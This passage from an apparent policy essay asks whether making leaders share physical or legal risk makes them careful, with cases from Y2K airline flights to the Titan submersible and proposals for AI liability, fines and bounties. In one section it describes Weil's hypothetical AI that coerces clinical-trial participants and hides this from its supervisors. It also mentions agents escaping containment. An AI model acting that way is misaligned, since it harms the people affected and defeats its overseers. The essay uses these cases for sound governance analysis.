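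Company leaders in their forties do not have that excuse. For a man with a 0.3% yearly risk of death, an 11-day pause adds about a 1 in 11,000 chance of dying before AI can save him. If the pause made AI even slightly safer, he should welcome it. Fear of dying first is therefore unlikely to explain why these leaders are reluctant to pause for longer.

Children and grandchildren change the calculation for an old leader. Suppose the man of 80 has two children of about 50 and four grandchildren of about 20, and values each of their lives as highly as his own. The yearly risk of death is about 0.4% for each child and 0.1% for each grandchild, so the average for all seven people, including him, is about 1%. He would then accept a year's delay if it lowered a 5% risk to just under 4%. This is close to what the average person in the world would want, so Herd was right to mention officials' families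 too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out the argument in much more detail. He compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left on average, and AI that went well would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching it raises their life expectancy if

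(1 − the chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as the chance of death is below about 97%. For a leader with eight years left, the limit is 99.4%.

These limits are very high because they give a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, as Bostrom assumes in some of his later models, the limit falls to about 44% for the average person and 80% for the leader. Even without this discount, the average person's limit would be 33% if AI added only 20 years to the average life. Bostrom also recognises that few people would take an even chance of doubling their remaining years or dying at once. The limits also compare launching now only with never launching. When his models allow waiting for AI to become safer, the best delay is often a few months or years.

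In several of Bostrom's models, it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, because safety research goes fastest once researchers have the real system to study. Amodei and Kokotajlo also think a pause is most useful late. This fairly broad agreement about when to pause can be easy to miss because people disagree about how long the pause should last. Bostrom warns, however, that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by exempting military projects or pushing the work towards less scrupulous countries.

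Bostrom notes that, other things being equal, old and sick people should want AI sooner than young and healthy people. An old person may prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake, but young people also have parents and grandparents who would benefit from getting AI sooner, and he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. That may be true of the population as a whole, but not of an 80-year-old ruler, whose parents are almost certainly dead and whose closest relatives are mostly younger. Concern for family should therefore make old leaders more patient, if they have families they care about.

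Some replies to Bostrom were hostile. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds it abhorrent to argue for acceleration in present circumstances, partly with his own survival in mind. He is 58, and writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether he lives to 65 or dies in an AI apocalypse. A man his age has roughly a 5% chance of dying of ordinary causes in the next seven years. If he thinks AI is more likely than that to kill him in the same period, he has more to fear from AI than from ordinary causes. So people who care equally about staying alive can disagree about how fast to develop AI just because they disagree about the risk.

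On LessWrong, one critic of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* accepted its arithmetic but said the paper assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. He expected people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he was examining only the interests of people now alive and would not endorse that as a complete view. The narrow view is still the right one for examining what a selfish leader might want. A leader who cared about future generations would have a further reason to wait, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

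An earlier essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger risks than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. Suppose a ruler would not launch a system with a 60% chance of killing everyone, but would launch it at 30%. A technique that halved the danger would then raise the world's risk from zero to 30%.

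There is little evidence that any leader has favored faster AI development in the hope of living longer. In September 2025 a microphone at a parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both aged 72, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150, but neither mentioned AI. Trump, who turned 80 in June 2026, has justified speed by citing China and the economy, not his own health. Sanders, who is 85, wants a ban, even though by this selfish reasoning he has more to gain from haste than Trump does.

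## What happened when decision-makers had to share the physical risk?

Fear of death does not reliably make leaders careful, but governments and armies have sometimes tried to use it for that purpose. A personal-stake mechanism is a rule that makes decision-makers bear part of the risk they create. Few such rules involve physical danger, and hardly anyone has measured their effects, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

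### Four ways a forced stake could work

If a law made the director of a dam live in the valley below it, she might put more effort into safety, because she would drown if the dam burst. This would help only if she could reduce the danger. If she had no money for repairs, the law would frighten her without making anyone safer.

She might also get better information. Caplan thinks people check their comfortable beliefs when an error would hurt them, so she would have a reason to ask her engineers for bad news instead of punishing them for reporting it.

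The law would also change who takes the job. A candidate who planned to neglect the dam would look for work elsewhere. But the engineer who best understood the danger might refuse the job too, leaving it to someone who saw no danger.

Finally, the neighbours might feel safer with the director living among them. That would not make the dam any safer, and if she has misjudged the danger, it will keep families in the valley who ought to leave. The reassurance also depends on her moving by choice, which would show that she trusts the dam. Obeying a law that requires the move shows only that she would rather live in the valley than lose her job.

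### Airline chiefs on New Year's Eve 1999

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so people feared they would treat 2000 as 1900 and fail (the Y2K problem, or millennium bug). Early in 1999, the Chinese government ordered the heads of the country's airlines to be in the air on 1 January 2000. The aim was to win public confidence, according to the South China Morning Post's *Mainland orders air chiefs aloft in acid test of Y2K readiness*.

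Reports differ on how firm the order was. Arthur (1999), in *Millennium Bug Watch*, wrote that the executives "must be in the air", but Calder (1999), in *Inside the World of Travel*, described a directive that asked them to consider flying. The Irish Times, in *China takes on fears of Y2K air risk*, could not establish whether they had volunteered, but said the government had made clear what it expected. Even if they were only asked, executives of Chinese state airlines probably didn't feel free to refuse.

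Some of the airline executives planned to fly the planes themselves. Zhang Fugui, Air China's deputy head and a former pilot, was to fly a plane from Shenzhen to Beijing on 31 December, and his boss, Wang Lian, was to fly it back the next day. At China Southern, the president booked himself on a flight to California and a vice-president, Li Fenghua, planned to pilot a Boeing 757, according to the South China Morning Post's *Executive ready to pilot airline's Y2K destiny*. A Reuters report, *China Sees a Clear Dawn* (2000), confirms that a China Eastern jet carrying top company officials flew from Shanghai to Beijing without incident. There seems to be no public list of the other executives who flew.

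Jane Garvey, who headed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that runs American air traffic control, volunteered to fly on New Year's Eve 1999. In October 1998 a senator asked her about an internet rumour that the FAA would ground all domestic flights that night. She said it was untrue and added, "I plan to be flying that night," according to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers push FAA officials for progress on year 2000 fixes* (1998). Route Fifty's *Readying for 2000* (1998) reports that she and the head of the FAA's Y2K programme repeatedly denied that the trip was a publicity stunt.

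The airline cancelled the first two flights the FAA chief booked for New Year's Eve. The third had 25 bookings for 138 seats, and two-thirds of those bookings were from the news media, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Chief Finds Flights Scarce on New Year's Eve*. She flew to Dallas with Senator Slade Gorton, who chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee, and reached San Francisco just after midnight. The president's Y2K adviser, John Koskinen, flew to New York.

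Air traffic control systems ran on Greenwich Mean Time, so their rollover to 2000 came at 7 p.m. in Washington. Aviation Week's *One True Y2K Test Will Come Before Garvey's Midnight Flight* therefore objected that being airborne at midnight in America would not test them. But Garvey was also in the air at 7 p.m., so she did face the real test. The objection applies better to China Eastern's two-hour flight across midnight in China, which would have landed long before the rollover at 8 a.m. Beijing time.

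Arthur also reported the criticism that such gestures meant little because the main worry was whether ground-based systems would let planes take off and land safely. China's aviation authority, not the airlines, ran those systems, so the order put the executives in danger from equipment they could not repair. Tech Monitor, citing the Financial Times, reported that the heads of some smaller airlines lacked the resources to solve their own Y2K problems.

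The Los Angeles Times' *Airlines' Y2K Readiness* called the Chinese policy "management by mortal fear" and said it gave executives the best possible incentive to prepare. That seems doubtful, because they already had a stronger one. Suppose the bug gave each plane in the air a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing. If Garvey, the head of the FAA, valued her life at $10 million, she would have been willing to pay $1,000 to avoid that risk. But 1,335 commercial flights were in the air at the rollover, so there would have been about a one in eight chance that at least one crashed, which would have given her reason to worry even if she wasn't on a plane.

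Executives in the air also can't manage a crisis on the ground. Qantas, the Australian airline, planned to keep its top executives on the ground to respond to problems. According to CBS News' *FAA: We Passed A Y2K Test*, its chief executive also cited the uncertainty of flying that night, so they may also have been worried about their own safety. Koskinen had to find a flight that would get him back to the White House crisis centre the same night.

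The FAA had a better source of information than Garvey's flight. In April 1999, it set the clocks in a test system at Denver airport forward to 2000 and checked that controllers could still track an approaching plane and talk to its pilot. If the test had revealed a fault, the FAA would have had months to fix it before any passenger was in danger, whereas it would have been too late to fix a fault discovered during Garvey's flight.

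It is hard to tell whether the flights reassured anyone. Fewer American flights were in the air at the rollover than the 3,100 a year earlier, according to *No, Planes Didn't Fall From Sky* (2000), a Reuters report. Airlines attributed this to people wanting to be at parties, and fewer than 10% of potential travellers told an industry poll they would avoid flying that night for safety or other reasons. In China, about 38,000 people booked flights for 1 January. China Eastern had also doubled its insurance cover for passengers on New Year's Eve, the Los Angeles Times' *TRAVEL* reports, and this may have reassured them more than the presence of the airline's president on a plane.

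Zhang Qi, the official in charge of China's Y2K work, said the directors' willingness to fly showed their strong confidence that they had solved the problem. But if the government had ordered them to fly, their doing so would not show confidence. Garvey's flight was better evidence of confidence because she chose to make it, though she could not easily have backed out after promising it publicly.

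China's lack of serious problems doesn't show that its order worked, because nothing serious went wrong anywhere else either. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising", because many countries had started their repairs late. Some learned from countries that had started earlier, some turned their computers' clocks back, and some switched to manual operation. China would probably have avoided serious problems without the order too. To find out what the order achieved, someone would need to compare the repairs Chinese airlines made after it with those of similar airlines elsewhere, and nobody seems to have done so.

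### Builders, parachute riggers and members of Congress

The rule for builders that Taleb and Sandis admire does appear in Hammurabi's Babylonian code. The code sets a builder's fee at two shekels of silver for each sar of house, about 36 square metres. The next law requires the builder's death if the house collapses and kills its owner. If the collapse kills the owner's son instead, the code requires the death of the builder's son. The builder must also replace any destroyed property and rebuild the house at his own expense.

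Nobody knows whether Babylonian houses became safer. No figures for collapses survive, and historians doubt that courts routinely applied the code, because the surviving court records rarely cite it. Some think the king published it mainly to advertise his justice. The rule also differs from the law about the dam, because the builder is in danger from the house itself only if he happens to be inside. He may escape the penalty by leaving town or blaming an earthquake, whereas excuses wouldn't protect the dam's director from a flood.

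US Army parachute riggers share the physical danger more directly. They have to qualify as paratroopers, and students at the Army's rigger school jump with a parachute they have packed. In their pledge, riggers promise to be ready to jump with any parachute they have certified.

In theory, this rule works because of the word "any." Suppose a rigger packs 2,000 parachutes a year and makes four jumps, each with a parachute his commander picks at random. If careless work gave every parachute an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal failure, his own risk of death would rise by 1 in 2,500 a year, equivalent to a loss of $4,000. Among the other jumpers, there would be one extra death every five years on average. He bears only a five-hundredth of the added risk, but since he doesn't know which parachutes he will get, he can protect himself only by packing them all carefully. By contrast, a Chinese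 airline executive who knew which plane he would be on could have that one checked and neglect the rest.

The rule also suits the job because, unlike most policymakers, the rigger controls the quality of his own work, faces immediate danger, and knows exactly what he ought to do.

There is no good evidence on how many lives the rule saves. Packing errors rarely kill paratroopers, and most injuries recorded in studies of military jumps are put down to hard landings. But the Army also has inspectors check parachutes at several stages of packing, and its jumpers carry a reserve. Civilian riggers in the United States can get a licence without jumping, and the reserve parachutes they pack rarely fail either. Inspections may therefore be the main reason packing errors kill so few paratroopers. A fair test would compare the mistakes of riggers who have to jump with those of riggers who don't, with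 the same training and inspections for both groups.

Rules that subject legislators to their own laws usually expose them to expense and inconvenience rather than a risk of death. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, limits the health plans that the federal government may offer members of Congress and their office staff to those created under the Act or sold through its insurance exchanges. Senator Charles Grassley, who championed the idea, wanted legislators to experience the system they had made for other people.

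In 2013 the government's personnel office softened the effect of requiring members of Congress to use a health insurance exchange. It ruled that they could buy their plans through Washington's exchange for small businesses, with the government still paying most of the premium. They therefore did not face the full prices that many Americans with similar incomes paid on an exchange. Members could also pay a modest annual fee to see a doctor at the Capitol.

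No study seems to have tested whether the clause changed how members voted on health care. The closest thing to a test came in 2017, when House Republicans tried to repeal much of the Act. Their bill would have let states waive some protections for sick people, but it exempted Congress's own plans from those waivers. After journalists noticed, the House voted 429 to 0 to remove the exemption, and it passed the repeal bill 217 to 213 the same day.

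Members clearly did not want to be seen exempting themselves, and most of those who supported the bill were willing to be formally subject to its effects. They risked little in practice because their plans came from Washington's exchange, and the city's Democratic government was unlikely to ask for a waiver. Neither bill became law.

In 1995 Congress passed the Congressional Accountability Act, which applied federal workplace laws, including safety rules, to Congress itself. Inspectors counted roughly 13,000 hazards in its buildings in 2005–2006 and roughly 5,400 in 2009–2010. The drop suggests that the inspections made the buildings safer, but it isn't evidence that sharing the risk made members write better safety laws for everyone else. The worst hazards didn't threaten members. In 2006 the inspectors' office filed a complaint about asbestos and crumbling concrete in the utility tunnels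 beneath the Capitol, where a small maintenance crew worked.

### The Titan submersible

Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, had as large a personal stake in safety as any rule could have given him. He designed the submersible Titan and piloted it himself. On 18 June 2023, its hull imploded during a descent to the wreck of the Titanic, killing him and the four other people on board.

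The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced the results of a two-year investigation. The report found that Rush had ignored safety warnings, evaded regulations and been negligent, and the lead investigator called the deaths preventable (Michigan Public, 2025). Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report* quotes the report's finding that he "exerted full control" over the company's operations and engineering decisions. His pivotality was therefore close to 1, and he was in the same danger as his passengers. The incentive model predicts that someone in his position will be very careful if he knows the size of the risk.

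Rush had plenty of chances to learn about the danger. Most deep-diving submersibles have hulls of steel or titanium, usually spherical, but Titan's was mainly a cylinder of carbon fibre. OceanGate never checked that the finished cylinder was as strong as the design assumed, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. The company relied on microphones to warn the pilot of a failure in time to surface, but it had not tested whether they would. In July 2022 people heard a loud bang as Titan came up from a dive. OceanGate's strain readings from the hull changed afterwards, but the company kept using it.

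Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, reports that people also repeatedly told Rush how dangerous the vessel was. In 2018 OceanGate fired David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, after he criticised the hull. At a recorded meeting that January, Rush told Lochridge that he had no wish to die and thought diving in Titan was "one of the safest things I will ever do". When an expedition leader emailed Rush that year to warn that he might get people killed, Rush replied that he took such claims as "a serious personal insult".

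A personal stake does little to deter an overconfident person, because its effect depends on how much risk he thinks he is taking. If Rush thought a dive carried a 5% chance of death, it would have cost him the equivalent of $500,000. If he thought the chance was one in a million, it would have cost him $10. Making him dive more often would not have corrected the error, and may have made it worse. Titan had made 13 dives to the Titanic's depth before 2023. Even if each had carried a 5% chance of disaster, it would have had about an even chance of surviving all 13. The dives were therefore weak evidence that it was safe, and they were damaging the hull.

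The physical risk also helped drive out cautious people whom OceanGate should have kept. Tony Nissen, a former engineering director, testified that he refused Rush's request to pilot the submersible because he didn't trust the operations crew, and OceanGate later fired him too. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes the Coast Guard's finding that the company used the firing of senior staff to keep others quiet. Those who stayed and dived were more likely to share Rush's confidence. His presence probably also reassured passengers, since a chief executive who dives with them seems to have every reason to know that the vessel is safe.

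The disaster had causes besides overconfidence. OceanGate was short of money in 2023 and had stored Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter, which weakened the hull, according to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*. Rush also had a company and a reputation to protect, but he is unlikely to have boarded for these reasons if he had expected the hull to fail. Lord Thomson, aboard the airship R101, and Marshal Nedelin, beside his missile, also died after hearing of the danger, but unlike Rush, neither had designed the machine.

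A personal stake may still be useful, despite Rush's death. Victor Vescovo, an American investor, piloted his own submersible to the deepest point of the ocean in 2019, and he had an independent classification society certify it for repeated dives to that depth. No independent body had reviewed Titan's design. Both men risked their lives, so the important difference was the outside check. An inspector with the power to stop the dives might have saved Rush, even without sharing the risk.

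### A nuclear code beside a volunteer's heart

An officer follows the US president everywhere with a case containing the nuclear launch codes. In 1981, Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who studied negotiation, suggested instead implanting the code in a capsule next to the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a butcher's knife. To launch the weapons, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands, but would face no physical risk himself. *The Heart of Deterrence* (Wellerstein 2012) reprints Fisher's proposal from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

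Fisher worried that a president would be too distant from the deaths he ordered. He imagined a president at a staff meeting approving a numbered war plan in jargon that hid what would happen to people. Having to use the knife would make him look at someone and realise "what an innocent death is". Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were horrified and said that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, and that he might never push the button.

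Fisher reported their reply without answering it, presumably because he thought it made his point. Task & Purpose's *Should Presidents Be Required To Physically Murder An Aide* interprets it that way, arguing that if killing one man at close quarters is unbearable, killing millions from a distance should be at least as hard. This is a good answer to the claim that the killing would "distort" a president's judgment, which assumes that he judges well when he feels nothing. But strong feelings can also mislead. Much of the horror comes from the blood and the knife, and would remain even if the volunteer's death could save a city.

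A president would also face the same horror of killing the volunteer whether he wanted to fire one weapon at a ship or a thousand at cities. Once he had done it, nothing in the rule would stop him from firing more. The rule would therefore restrain him much more from starting a nuclear war than from expanding one.

The volunteer could weaken deterrence, because a threat to retaliate works only if the enemy believes it. Suppose an enemy would gain 1 from an attack and lose 100 if the United States retaliated. The threat deters him as long as he thinks the chance of retaliation is above 1%. If the volunteer cut that chance from 90% to 20%, the threat would still deter an attack on America. But if the enemy saw only a 3% chance that America would start a nuclear war to defend an ally, and the volunteer cut it to 0.5%, the ally would lose its protection. The objection is therefore much stronger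 for promises to allies than for the defence of the United States itself. The volunteer might also lead to worse presidents, since people who could not imagine killing the volunteer might not run for the office.

In the mid-1980s, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Owen Chamberlain suggested something closer to a true personal stake. He wanted the 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower to send a family member to live in the other, though he called the idea a gimmick. Wellerstein, who found the letter containing the proposal in Chamberlain's papers, notes that ordinary people's children were already hostages to nuclear war, so the plan would only have made the leaders' position more like everyone else's.

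In an all-out war the plan would have added little danger, because a general's daughter might die in Washington as easily as in Moscow. It would have mattered more to a leader who hoped to win with a surprise attack, or who had room for his family in a bunker, because his own missiles could kill his child whatever the enemy did in return. But Chamberlain was willing to accept nephews and nieces, so a ruthless leader could have kept his own children at home.

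## What personal stakes could AI governance impose?

A court can't punish anyone for human extinction, because everyone would be dead. A law that threatened company leaders with prison for causing it would therefore give them no more reason to be careful than the risk of their own deaths already does.

Courts would still work after a smaller catastrophe, but they can't take more from a company than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 2% risk of causing $100 billion of damage. Its expected bill is $2 billion, the same as the expected cost to the public. If the damage would instead be $10 trillion, the expected cost to the public rises to $200 billion, but the company's expected bill is still $2 billion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that once the damage is enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much more harm it does. Its executives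 usually have even less to lose, since they don't normally owe the company's debts.

### Penalties before the disaster

The usual answer is to punish dangerous conduct, or accidents that could easily have been much worse, before a catastrophe happens, because afterward there may be no court to impose a penalty or no defendant able to pay it. A company leader might face a fine for skipping a required safety test, for example, whether or not the system later hurts anyone.

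Inspectors won't catch every violation, so the fine has to be larger than the gain from breaking the rule. If skipping the test is worth $5 million to the leader, the fine must exceed $5 million divided by the chance that inspectors catch him.

| Chance that inspectors catch him | Fine needed to deter him |
|---|---|
| 100% | $5 million |
| 50% | $10 million |
| 10% | $50 million |
| 1% | $500 million |

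He may not have that much money. If he owns $30 million, no fine will deter him unless the chance of detection is above one in six. Lawmakers can then add prison time or pay for better detection. Raising the chance of detection from 1% to 10% deters him as much as multiplying the fine by ten, and it also lets inspectors stop more of the dangerous work.

A fine based on expected harm would be far larger. The economist Robin Hanson proposed setting fines at the expected harm divided by the chance of detection, and Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* applies his formula to human extinction. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8.2 billion people has an expected harm of $82 billion. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine comes to $820 billion.

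Fines of that size would make the leader take everybody's lives into account when he decides whether to skip the test. If lawmakers have already decided that nobody should skip it, they don't have to estimate the risk of extinction. They only have to make the penalty outweigh what he stands to gain, which requires knowing what that is. For the founder of a company that might dominate the world economy, it could be billions of dollars, or a place in history that he wouldn't trade for any amount of money.

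### Lawsuits, prison and pay

Tsetis (2026) argues in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that AI executives should face personal legal consequences when they knowingly put the public at risk. The simplest way would be to let victims sue the executive who approved a dangerous release.

Good historical evidence suggests that this kind of liability can work. Bank managers in nineteenth-century New England could lose their own property if their bank failed. New marriage laws then put a wife's property out of reach of her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran found that banks whose managers had married after the change took on more debt relative to their capital and lost more in the depression of 1873–78. But these banks were small enough that a manager's own wealth could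 cover a meaningful part of the losses, whereas no AI company leader could cover much of the losses from a catastrophe.

Modern companies also protect their executives by promising to pay their legal costs and buying them insurance. The legal scholars Black, Cheffins and Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies paid anything from their own pockets. A law meant to give executives a personal stake would have to forbid this protection, at least for serious misconduct.

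Most current proposals for civil liability target the company. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Companies can try to pass such costs on to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A stranger harmed by the AI could still sue the provider, having never agreed to those terms, but the provider might then try to recover the money from its customer.

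A prison sentence is harder to pass on than a financial penalty, because insurance can't cover it. Courts can also impose one without waiting for a disaster. Don Blankenship, who ran the coal company Massey Energy, was sentenced to a year in prison for conspiring to break mine safety rules. An explosion at one of Massey's mines killed 29 men in 2010, but prosecutors did not have to prove that he caused it.

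Two bills in Congress would create criminal penalties related to AI. One of them, the AI Agent Accountability Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, covers hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agents could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". To imprison anyone, prosecutors would need to show that a particular person was guilty, which could be hard in a large company where many people each know a little. The "had reason to know" standard helps because a law that punished executives only for what they knew would give them a reason to avoid finding out.

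The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence is harsher. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that certain company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and the company could lose its intellectual property. These penalties could apply to reckless work on a banned system even if it caused no accident. The bill also calls for international agreements, because the obvious way to evade the ban would be to move the work abroad.

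Governments can also make companies delay pay or reclaim it later. British bank regulators used to make the most senior managers wait at least seven years for the last part of a bonus, but cut this to four in 2025. Listed American companies have to reclaim executive bonuses that were based on incorrect accounts, even from executives who did nothing wrong. An AI rule could require a company to hold back part of a leader's pay for five years and cancel it if a regulator found that the company had hidden a dangerous test result.

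Such a rule should probably hold back cash rather than shares, because a leader who is owed shares gains if the company races ahead. Companies could evade the rule by paying higher salaries. It would also have no effect on a leader who takes almost no pay. Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance.

### Damages for near misses

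In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to make companies pay for catastrophes that did not happen. He imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The AI can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it tricks and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000.

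Ordinary damages would be $10 million, but the company couldn't have known beforehand that its deceptive AI would do nothing worse. Suppose a jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Weil would have the company pay the expected cost, $2 billion, in punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses. Each victim would receive an extra $20 million. To avoid such windfalls, he suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that part of the money could go to a fund for AI safety.

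American courts would not award these punitive damages today. They usually require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the ordinary damages. He acknowledges both obstacles and thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules, though a state could not overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution.

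*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for one victim's share, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for the company to pay for, which is $2 billion in the example. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total loss the company could expect to cause in accidents it can pay for. EP measures how closely the victim's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophe. It is 1 if a precaution that halves the injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if the same precaution cuts that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

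The formula includes EP because a company might otherwise prevent small accidents without reducing the larger danger. An AI trained never to cheat in clinical trials could still cause harm given a better opportunity. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could give companies a strong incentive to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much to prevent a catastrophe, and says this is why the formula must put heavy weight on EP. The result therefore depends on a number that nobody yet knows how to measure.

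The example also seems to set the damages too low. The company pays only if its AI fails in this small, visible way. If the chance of that was 10%, the company's expected payment was only $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. The damages would have to be $20 billion to make up for the nine times in ten when the company pays nothing, just as a fine has to be higher when offenders may not be caught. Weil's formula accounts for this if CT is the loss the company could have expected beforehand. But he suggests estimating CT from the harm the AI actually did, which again makes the damages too low.

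Damages also depend on near misses happening. Weil accepts that companies may still take too much risk if they are confident there won't be any.

He would also require developers to buy liability insurance before deploying a dangerous system, with more coverage for more capable systems. A company too confident to fear a lawsuit would still have to convince an insurer or find enough capital of its own to cover the risk. The submersible company OceanGate avoided a similar independent check. But an insurer that covers $1 billion has no reason to care about losses beyond that, and California and New York don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages. Unless that changes, premiums would reflect the risk of ordinary accidents but not of catastrophe.

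Insurance and punitive damages apply to the company, and affect its leader mainly through his shares. If he owns 2%, a $2 billion judgment costs him about $40 million. A leader with no shares would lose nothing directly, though his board might fire him.

### Paying informants

Extinction Bounties, a website that develops Hanson's ideas, proposes a more direct stake. The law would list a few activities that could end civilization. Anyone who proved in court that someone was doing one of them would collect a large fine from the violator, and an insurer would guarantee the payment. Insurers would charge dangerous people high premiums or refuse to cover them. Extinction Bounties proposes the method only for extinction risks because using it for everyday offences would leave no room for discretion or warnings.

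Extinction Bounties suggests that the fine could be modest, about $1 million for anyone caught developing new frontier models, on the theory that talented people with many other career options wouldn't risk even that. A rich backer might pay the fine and carry on, so informants could claim another bounty for each further period of work, perhaps for each person and each day.

Daily fines, however, reward informants for waiting. An informant with proof against a team of 20 would collect $20 million if she reported it on the first day, but could claim $200 million if she waited ten days, while the dangerous work continued. The risk that another informant might file first would help discourage waiting. A better rule would limit her claim to the days before she had proof, though the date she obtained it would be hard to establish.

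Large rewards could also encourage people to fabricate evidence. Extinction Bounties claims that guaranteed payment would stop even governments from escaping, but a government that doesn't want to pay can refuse to join the scheme. The plan is better suited to private companies in countries with reliable courts.

The United States already pays informants in other fields. People who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission paid one informant $279 million in 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that California's AI law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but the law does not pay them. Protection from being fired may not be enough to persuade an engineer to report if she owns valuable shares in her company.

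### Named managers in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. In response, Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime in March 2016. Every bank must give regulators a document setting out each senior manager's responsibilities. Regulators can fine or ban a manager if the bank breaks a rule in her area and they show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank isn't allowed to pay the fine for her.

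In the best-known case, Barclays chief executive Jes Staley tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague. The case involved no loss to the bank, but in 2018 regulators fined him about £642,000 and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. He had earned nearly £4 million the year before, and he kept his job. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000 over a failed computer upgrade that had locked customers out of their accounts.

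A separate law allows up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail. Nobody has gone to prison under it. Prosecutors would have to prove that the manager knew of the risk, that her conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect, and that her decision caused the failure.

It is unclear whether the regime made banks safer. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of firms surveyed said it had improved individual behavior, but they were answering their own regulator. Britain also made banks hold more capital and separate ordinary banking from trading in the same period, and nobody has convincingly isolated the regime's effect. The regime is mainly useful as evidence that a modern government can assign bankers a personal stake, since the New England study is better evidence that such a stake changes their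 behavior.

An AI version could require each company to name the people responsible for containing agents during tests, protecting models from theft and approving releases. A regulator could then act after an agent escaped, even if nobody was hurt. The hardest part would be deciding what counts as reasonable steps. Bank supervisors have long experience of judging whether lending is careful, but Weil points out that nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI safe. A regulator could fairly punish a manager for ignoring a failed test, but not for being wrong about a question that no expert could answer.

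### What AI laws ask of named people

None of the main AI laws appears to impose fines or prison sentences on individual executives for catastrophic risks their companies take.

| Law or agreement | Who has the main duties | Closest thing to a personal duty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Officers and directors must be shown staff's safety reports each quarter |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | None with a personal penalty |
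| Illinois' SB 315 | Large developers | Outside auditors must check the company each year |
| EU AI Act | Companies that provide AI models | Foreign companies must appoint a representative in the EU |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed | Executives' signatures and a board committee |

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *California § 22757.15* (California Legislature, 2025) sets a penalty for "a large frontier developer" of at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The rule about quarterly reports may matter more to executives than the fine, because executives who have received a warning from their own staff can't easily tell a court that they knew nothing.

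The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance but set no penalty for those staff. A later rewrite brought the law closer to California's, with company fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois requires annual independent audits from 2028.

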